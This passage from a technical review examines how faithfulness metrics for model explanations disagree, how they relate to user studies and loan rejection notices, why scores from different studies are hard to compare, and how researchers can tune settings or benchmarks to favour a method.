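The only fitted value is the constant α<sub>0</sub>, which sets the average level. The score is R², which is 1 if g matches the model's outputs on new records and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average.

If the four features in the lending model are independent coin flips, the correct curves give 4 points to income, 3 to savings and 1 to the payment record. Their sum has an R² of 0.96, and the missing 0.04 comes from the interaction. An explanation that gives 8 points to the unused pension has an R² of −2.4, which is far worse than predicting the average. However, if income and the pension always occur together, moving income's 4 points to the pension doesn't change any prediction, so the metric can't detect that mistake.

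Selbæk and Hammer applied the new metric and five established ones to four explanation methods, using 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. They then deliberately damaged each explanation, either by adding noise to the curves or by shuffling each curve's values so that they were matched to the wrong feature values. A metric should rank the original explanation above the damaged one, and guessing would be right half the time.

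| Metric | Correlation with the new metric | Correct after mild noise | Correct after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.45 | 94% | 99.8% |
| New metric | – | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.04 | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness (Gini index) | 0.01 | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0.00 | 34% | 28% |

The correlations compare how the metrics rank the four methods for the same model and data. When Selbæk and Hammer pooled all the datasets and models into one ranking, the correlation rose to 0.63 for the faithfulness correlation metric and fell to 0.12 for infidelity. Single-model figures are more useful to someone choosing an explanation method, because the model has usually already been chosen.

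The shuffling test is strong evidence against using sparseness or complexity as a sign of accuracy. Both usually gave the damaged explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that noise happens to inflate one feature, which makes the explanation look more concentrated.

Infidelity's failure is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect a mismatch between the metric and the explanations. Yeh and colleagues proved that when the random changes are small, an attribution scores well on infidelity if it matches the model's slopes. The explanations in this experiment instead report contributions relative to a reference point, so a feature can have a steep slope and still contribute nothing if its value is at the reference point.

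Max-sensitivity probably did well on this test because noise and shuffling both make a smooth curve jagged, so the explanation changes more between similar inputs. If the damage had replaced each curve with a flat line, max-sensitivity would have given the damaged version a perfect score. Passing this test therefore shows only that a metric can detect errors that make curves jagged.

Selbæk and Hammer's metric was slightly less accurate than faithfulness correlation, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They don't claim that their metric is the best.

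### Whether high scores help people

Even if every metric ranked explanations in the same order, the top-ranked explanation might not help anyone. Several experiments have compared the metrics' scores with what people can do with the explanations.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021) asked online workers to label images with the help of different explanations, and measured the workers' accuracy and speed. The automated metrics didn't rank the explanation methods consistently or reflect how useful the explanations were to the workers.

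Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 experts who worked with a classifier's predictions on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. Heat maps were no more effective than similar images from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the classifier alone. The heat maps' automated scores correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together.

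Colin and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, with 1,150 participants. People saw a model's decisions with explanations and then predicted its decisions on new images. The tasks included finding the flaw in a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, and learning how a model recognised kinds of leaves. The usefulness of the attribution methods varied widely between tasks, and faithfulness scores were poor predictors of how useful a method would be.

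Faithfulness scores can be right even when they don't match how much the explanations help people. The boat classifier relies on water, so a faithful heat map would highlight the water, which doesn't help someone decide whether the picture contains a boat. An unfaithful map that traces the boat's outline might help a lot. In this task, a good measure of faithfulness could correlate weakly or even negatively with usefulness.

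Colin and colleagues' task is a fairer test, because predicting the model requires knowing what it does. A person who sees that the map highlights the water can guess that the classifier will miss a boat on a trailer. A weak correlation on this task shows that the scores don't identify the explanations that help people predict the model. It doesn't show whether the scores are inaccurate or people can't extract the information from an accurate map.

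Selbæk and Hammer's metric could help separate the two, since they describe it as an automated version of this task. If a simple formula could predict the model from an explanation but people couldn't, the problem would be how the explanation presents the information. If neither could, the explanation might not contain the information, or might contain it in a form that adding up curves can't use.

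The small number of methods also limits these studies. There are only 24 ways to rank four methods, so two unrelated rankings will match exactly about 4% of the time. A correlation near zero is also only weak evidence of no relationship. Recruiting another thousand participants would give a more precise estimate of each method's usefulness, but it wouldn't add any methods to the comparison.

People and metrics sometimes agree, as the radiologists and the EVAL-X score did about the worst method for chest X-rays. But agreement about the worst method is only weak evidence that a metric can choose between two reasonable explanations.

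Asking people for their opinion is a poor substitute for testing what they can do. Fresz and colleagues point out that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, which can distort the results of user studies.

### Three readings of the disagreement

One reading is that an explanation has a true level of faithfulness, which the metrics measure with errors caused by small samples, unfamiliar inputs and poor choices of baseline. The remedy would then be to validate the metrics and discard the bad ones, as Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover recommend.

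The metrics may also disagree because they measure different properties under one name. Researchers often report stability and sparsity alongside faithfulness as if all three measured quality, but they are clearly different properties. Faithfulness itself may cover more than one property, because some researchers care whether an explanation follows the model's internal calculation and others care only about the model's outputs. If so, these properties need separate names, and there is no reason to expect their metrics to agree.

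Shanklin and colleagues defend a third reading, that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should make accurate claims about the model's behaviour, but an attribution doesn't specify what it claims. Someone could read the attribution (4, 3, 1, 0) as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or as a claim that the top two features matter most. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

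To make the differences explicit, they write each measure in the same form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\bigr]$$

Here, e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's output. A researcher has to choose which altered inputs to compare with x (ν), how to score the explanation in each comparison (ℓ), and how to combine the results (𝒜). Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures this way, five of which appear in the table.

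| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in its favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Output falls | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output stays high | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | Features removed in order of importance | Output falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Attribution predicts the fall | Average |
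| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Attribution rises with the fall | Correlation |

The table shows, for example, that comprehensiveness and AOPC reward the same thing and differ only in which inputs they compare.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these differences can't be measurement error, because each formula defines a different quantity, even with unlimited data. This is convincing for their four-feature example, where every score is exact and the rankings still conflict, so more samples or a better-behaved model wouldn't remove the conflict.

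Shanklin and colleagues' argument against the second reading is weaker. They say the measures share one standard of accuracy because each compares the explanation with the model's outputs. But their framework includes only measures that make this comparison. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and would also leave out tests of whether the explanation follows the model's internal calculation. So the framework can't show whether researchers who use the excluded measures have the same concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures for attributions and selected features, and accept that all three readings can be partly right.

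The different interpretations seem to apply to different parts of the evidence. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even when both are exact because faithfulness is incompletely specified. The low correlations with stability and sparsity are to be expected, since these are different properties. But if a measure's score for one map depends on which random colours replaced the pixels, the variation is measurement error, and a clearer definition of faithfulness wouldn't remove it.

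A developer who mistakes an incompletely specified requirement for measurement error might average sufficiency and comprehensiveness to reduce the noise. But the two scores measure different things, so their average might not measure either.

### Explaining a rejected loan application

Shanklin and colleagues use American lenders' rejection notices to test how far a setting can determine the choices that faithfulness leaves open. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but it doesn't require lenders to use any particular method of choosing the reasons or to explain in the notice how a factor hurt the application.

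In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The method uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is the same as choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation.

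The setting does help with choosing the reference profile. The lender has to explain in the notice why it rejected the applicant instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with an approved applicant. The notices are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short, which is a reason to choose someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

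The rules give weaker support. One of their examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, but another uses the average of all applicants, so a lender could choose a less suitable reference and still follow an official example.

Interactions are harder to deal with. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5.

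| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and recent applications, because they have the largest Shapley shares. But correcting credit use alone would reduce the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

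Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this example but could fail in other cases. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, the list for an applicant with both problems would include neither, just as individual effects gave no weight to the income or the guarantor.

The best notice also depends on how much the applicant can change. Correcting the two factors with the largest individual effects, credit history and credit use, reduces the risk by only 4 points, because either correction removes the same penalty. Correcting the two factors with the largest Shapley shares reduces it by 5.5 points. Correcting late payments and either credit history or credit use reduces it by 7 points, the most for any pair, but neither ranking has such a pair at the top.

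This explanation would score highest on comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when all the listed factors change together. Comprehensiveness is therefore a sensible measure for helping applicants who can fix everything on the list. Individual effects are more useful to an applicant who can fix only one thing, and Shapley values may be more useful to someone who wants to know how responsibility for the rejection is divided. The law requires the "principal reasons" but doesn't specify which of these measures should identify them.

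## Why results from different studies are hard to compare

Scores from two studies can mean different things even when the metrics have the same name. For example, Sithakoul and colleagues tested integrated gradients on a neural network that predicts diamond prices and got a faithfulness correlation of 0.84. A tutorial for Quantus, a toolkit of metrics, applies the same method and metric to a network that classifies photographs and reports an average score of −0.02.

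| Setting | Diamond prices | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9 features | 50,176 pixels |
| Model | Small neural network | ResNet-18 |
| Output explained | Price, rescaled to 0–1 | Score for a given class |
| Removed at a time | 20% of the features | 224 pixels (0.4%) |
| Replacement | Zero | Black |
| Random sets per explanation | 20 | 100 |
| Signs of the attributions | Ignored | Kept |
| Explanations scored | 1,000 in each of 5 runs | 20 |
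| Average score | 0.84 | −0.02 |

These results don't show that integrated gradients works for tables but not for photographs. Blackening 224 scattered pixels probably changes the output very little, whichever pixels they are. The 20 scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, which is what chance alone would produce with 100 random sets and no real relationship. The tutorial's scores therefore provide almost no information about the attribution method, though this isn't a fault, since the tutorial is only meant to demonstrate the software.

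Two scores are comparable only if the studies used the same model, data, explained output, metric version, baseline, normalisation, treatment of signs, number of samples and averaging method. The studies here share only the attribution method and the name of the metric.

### How the settings change a score

Ignoring signs can make a correct explanation look wrong. When a model predicts a quantity such as a price, Sithakoul and colleagues compute faithfulness correlation from the absolute values of both the attributions and the changes in output. Suppose a lender's model gives 4 points for income, 2 for savings and 1 for a pension, and subtracts 4 for a recent default. For an applicant with all four, the attribution (4, 2, 1, −4) is correct, and its faithfulness correlation over pairs of features is 1 when signs are kept. Removing income and the default together leaves the applicant's score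 unchanged, but their absolute attributions add up to 8. Mismatches like this lower the correlation to −0.43 when absolute values are used.

Sithakoul and colleagues dropped the signs of the attributions because they found that keeping them gave less satisfactory results for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which depend on the order in which features are removed. But dropping the signs causes problems in a metric that adds attributions together.

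Normalisation can change how features rank if a later step ignores signs. One simple method subtracts the average attribution and divides by the standard deviation, which turns the lending model's (4, 3, 1, 0) into about (1.3, 0.6, −0.6, −1.3). If the next step ignores signs, pension, which the model doesn't use, ties with income as the most important feature.

Even a baseline of zero can mean different things. Sithakoul and colleagues rescale each feature by the rank of its values before their tests. Zero is then either the feature's lowest value or its median, depending on the version of the rescaling.

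Studies can also differ in which of a model's outputs they explain. For classifiers, Sithakoul and colleagues explain the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. If a model misclassifies a husky as a wolf, they would explain the output for "wolf", while a study that uses the true labels would explain the output for "husky".

Changing only the model can also change the score considerably. On the diamond data, the comprehensiveness of Shapley values was 0.110 for the neural network and 0.199 for XGBoost, although both models predicted prices almost perfectly. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP attributions of models that made the same decision, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. The rank correlation between the two attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression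 both rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

The models only had to agree on the yes/no decision, not on the underlying score, so they could work quite differently. If they do, faithful explanations of them should differ too, though Thackshanaramana presents the differences as a lottery for the person affected.

The score can also depend on whether the program averages before or after applying the test. Suppose a monotonicity test requires the second feature added to change the output no more than the first did. For two applicants, the output changes by 3 points and then 4, and for a third it changes by 9 and then 1. Only the third applicant passes, so the average score is 1/3. If the program averages the changes first, they become 5 and 3, and the score is 1.

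Sithakoul and colleagues probably averaged the explanations in each run before scoring them for monotonicity. Their monotonicity scores for diamond prices, and the spread of those scores over five runs, are all consistent with five results that are each a multiple of 1/8. A single set of eight comparisons per run would produce this pattern, but scoring 1,000 explanations separately and then averaging the scores almost certainly wouldn't.

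### One name, several formulas

Even when two studies use the same settings, their scores aren't comparable if the formulas differ. BEExAI, the benchmark by Sithakoul and colleagues, calculates "complexity" as an entropy, while xai_evals, the package by Seth and colleagues, calculates it as the share of non-zero attributions. The table shows how several versions score the correct attribution for the lending model, a slightly inaccurate estimate of it, and the false attribution that gives everything to the pension.

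| Version of complexity | (4, 3, 1, 0) | (4, 2.99, 1, 0.01) | (0, 0, 0, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Entropy divided by number of features | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of non-zero entries | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Number of non-zero entries | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The scores of 0.70 and 0.75 are for the same explanation, and they are close only by coincidence. For the slightly inaccurate estimate, the two scores are 0.71 and 1. A reader who saw 0.70 in one paper and 0.75 in another might think they were for different explanations of about equal complexity.

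Neither package seems to follow its own description exactly. Sithakoul and colleagues say they rescale entropy to run from 0 to 1, which suggests they divide it by its maximum. But on the diamond data, Kernel SHAP's attributions for the neural network have a complexity of 0.205 and a Gini index of 0.436. If 0.205 were a share of the maximum, nearly all the weight would be on one or two features and the Gini index would be about 0.8. The two figures are compatible if the program instead divides entropy by the number of features, nine, which would make the highest possible complexity only 0.24.

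For xai_evals, Seth and colleagues give one metric a formula that produces a share, but their sample result is 4.0 on data with four features, which is evidently a count. Their formula for faithfulness averages products of absolute values, so it can't be negative, but the sample result is −0.568. They also define a "faithfulness correlation" for images as a weighted average, which would be 4.1 for the lending model, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The package currently uses Quantus for its image metrics, so its output may be a real correlation despite the formula.

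Studies often define or interpret the same measure differently. Monotonicity is an extreme case, with at least seven definitions, but sufficiency varies too. If an explanation of the lending decision names income and savings, the original sufficiency formula gives a score of 1, where lower is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* reverses the sign, which gives −1, where higher is better. The formula in xai_evals multiplies the original score by the share of features selected, which gives 0.5. Seth and colleagues interpret a high score as good, although their formula gives lower scores to better explanations.

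### What the surveys counted

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in three evaluated its method only by showing examples, such as a few convincing heat maps, and one in five tested its method with users. The more recent counts of user studies found lower shares, 0.7% and 11%, but these figures are hard to compare because the surveys covered different samples of papers.

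Nauta and colleagues sorted evaluation methods by twelve properties: correctness, output-completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. Correctness is usually called faithfulness in this literature, compactness refers to an explanation's size, and continuity means stability under small changes. Others, such as context (whether an explanation suits its user's needs), are hard to reduce to a formula.

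Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced or used automated metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues use seven properties instead of twelve, and call size "parsimony" and faithfulness "fidelity". Their groups help researchers recognise the same idea under different names. But two metrics in the same group can use different baselines or samples, so their scores aren't necessarily comparable.

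### Shared software

Quantus addresses the differences between formulas by giving researchers the same code. Sithakoul and colleagues counted 37 metrics in it, though some are variants of one another. Quantus gives some of these variants separate names, which is useful because a paper that reports only "monotonicity" could have used either of two tests. In the tutorial, all 20 explanations pass the monotonicity test by Arya and colleagues, while the version by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez gives them scores from −0.66 to 0.92.

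In Quantus' *User guidelines*, the developers warn that their versions of the measures may differ from the originals, and that the original authors haven't verified them. Often the original authors didn't publish their code, and sometimes they left out the formula or the settings. The developers advise users to study how the settings affect the scores and to include a random explanation as a control. They also say that the settings should change with the task, so two researchers can use the same code, follow the guidelines and still get scores that can't be compared.

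OpenXAI fixes more of the choices. According to Sithakoul and colleagues, it offers 22 metrics and public leaderboards for six tabular datasets, with a neural network and a logistic regression model for each. Entries on one leaderboard use the same data and model, so their scores are much easier to compare. Its main weakness is that results from this restricted set may not apply to photographs, text or predictions of quantities. Being used on a leaderboard also doesn't make a metric valid. Two of OpenXAI's metrics, PGI and PGU, often gave the wrong explanation a better score when Rawal and colleagues tested models that hid their use of race or gender.

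BEExAI covers more than 50 tabular datasets and includes regression tasks, where models predict quantities. Sithakoul and colleagues average its results over five runs and publish the models and attributions, so others can rescore the same explanations with a different formula. Publishing them is probably the best protection against errors in the metrics, including their own. But their rules for signs differ between classification and regression, so a BEExAI score for one may not be comparable with a score for the other.

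### Choosing settings that favour one method

If several settings are equally defensible, a researcher can try them all and publish the one that suits a favoured method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much this freedom could be exploited. They scored three attribution methods by the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. They varied the group size (three options), the way pixels were replaced (two kinds of random noise, or blurring), and whether attributions were normalised. All 18 combinations used choices common in the literature.

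On handwritten digits, replacing uniform noise with blurring was enough to change the winner:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Slope map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods win on chest X-rays. On pictures of clothing and ordinary photographs, the slope map stayed first in every comparison they published, although they could narrow its lead. They could therefore manipulate the results on all four datasets, but this changed the winner on only two.

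They also searched for the settings that gave each method its best score. The slope map's score on X-rays improved from 23.28 to 4.23, but part of such changes probably comes from a difference in units. All three scores on the digits roughly doubled in one comparison and roughly halved in another, as would happen if the group size changed and the program didn't divide the area by the number of steps. Dividing by the number of steps would remove that effect, but not the reversal between noise and blurring.

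Even an honest researcher may favour the method they expected to perform best if they try a few settings and stop when the results look sensible. Readers can't detect this from the final score, so a paper should report every setting the researchers tried.

### Comparing ranks instead of scores

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods separately under each setting and averaging the ranks. The slope map had the best score on three of the four datasets under the original settings, apparently because those settings suited it. But it had the worst average rank over all the settings, at 0.41, compared with 0.29 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.31 for Kernel SHAP (lower is better).

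Averaging scores across settings makes it harder to benefit from picking one favorable setting, but researchers still have to choose which settings to include. Including several kinds of blurring, for example, would give blurring more weight in the average. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen set could make manipulation worse. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every explanation needs a score under every setting.

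Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. In one comparison on photographs, the three methods scored 74.21, 74.66 and 74.93, a range of less than 1%. The digit scores of 20.23, 23.94 and 25.19 span a range of nearly 25% but get the same ranks. Sithakoul and colleagues counted how often each method came first, which discards even more information. Because the top scores were often close, they also counted first and second places together.

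Average ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose method A beats method B in two of three settings, so their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. A researcher then adds methods C and D, which do worse than B in every setting but better than A in the setting where A lost to B. A drops from second to fourth place in that setting and its average rank rises to 2, while B's stays at 1.67. B now ranks ahead of A, although neither method's scores have changed. For the same reason, fifth place among 13 methods is not comparable with fifth place among 17.

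*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 explanation methods on 24 metrics, using a model that estimates the risk that a patient's cancer will return. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were among the top three for faithfulness, complexity and agreement with the tumour's location. Expected Gradients came second to last for faithfulness, although according to Ma and colleagues it had the best overall balance in LATEC, the larger benchmark that inspired theirs.

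The two benchmarks differ in their models, images, methods and metrics, so the reversal has no single explanation. Ranks within the cancer study were also unstable. A method's rank had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 5 places across the faithfulness metrics, compared with about 3.7 for random ranks. Ma and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing methods for a specific model and dataset, but on this evidence the choice for faithfulness would be close to arbitrary. They leave open how much the ranking depends on the baseline.

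### Optimising for the benchmark

A fixed test prevents researchers from choosing their own settings, but they can optimize for it. The wrapper from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* raises scores without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. The paper adds comprehensiveness to its reversed version of sufficiency, for a maximum total of 1. The wrapper raised this total, averaged over four ways of choosing words, from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

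The printed results for the random choice of words are identical on both datasets, so one row may be a copying mistake. Leaving out the random choice gives increases from 0.21 to 0.79 and from 0.08 to 0.91, so the conclusion doesn't depend on those results.

The same paper also describes a way to fool EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to detect explanations that secretly encode the answer. For each film review, the explanation listed the words most typical of the class the classifier had predicted. It used no other information from the classifier. With ten words, EVAL-X identified the class 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. The paper counts a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the ten-word explanation went undetected. With one word, accuracy was only 61.5%, and EVAL-X would have detected the explanation.

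This objection to EVAL-X is weaker than it seems, because a word such as "wonderful" is evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X correctly scores it as informative. The explanation is unfaithful because nobody checked whether the classifier used the word, which EVAL-X doesn't test. A second trick is more damaging, because someone who has the EVAL-X model can search a review for any single word that makes it give the desired answer, even if the word is poor evidence.

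The paper argues that trying to improve a benchmark score within the rules is legitimate, and is the purpose of a benchmark. A good benchmark is therefore one where these efforts produce better technology, as happened when researchers competed to reduce errors in image classification. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fail this test because a developer can get almost perfect scores without improving any explanation.

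### Whether there should be a standard metric

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that the lack of standard metrics slows research and makes results easy to manipulate. They also think regulators and developers need reliable metrics to check whether high-risk systems are transparent, as Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires. They propose core metrics that are hard to manipulate, with separate benchmarks for fields such as healthcare and finance.

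In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the American standards agency NIST made explanation accuracy one of its principles but didn't prescribe a formula for measuring it. In 2025, Seth and Sankarapu still described standardised, reliable metrics as absent.

The main argument against one standard metric is that no setting suits every task. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that a zero baseline can suit ordinary photographs but not images with a black background. The Quantus developers say that one metric is never enough to judge an explanation method, because each metric measures a different property. People can also need different explanations of the same decision, as the loan notices showed. A universal metric would also give every developer the same target to exploit.

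These arguments against a universal metric don't apply to a standard test for one narrow purpose. For loan notices, for example, regulators would first have to decide what the notice is for. They could then fix the baseline, the output and the number of reasons, and require lenders to report the results in the same form.

A standard would need reference code and worked examples with expected scores, as well as a formula. A worked example would have exposed the negative "faithfulness" score in xai_evals, a package Seth and Sankarapu helped write.
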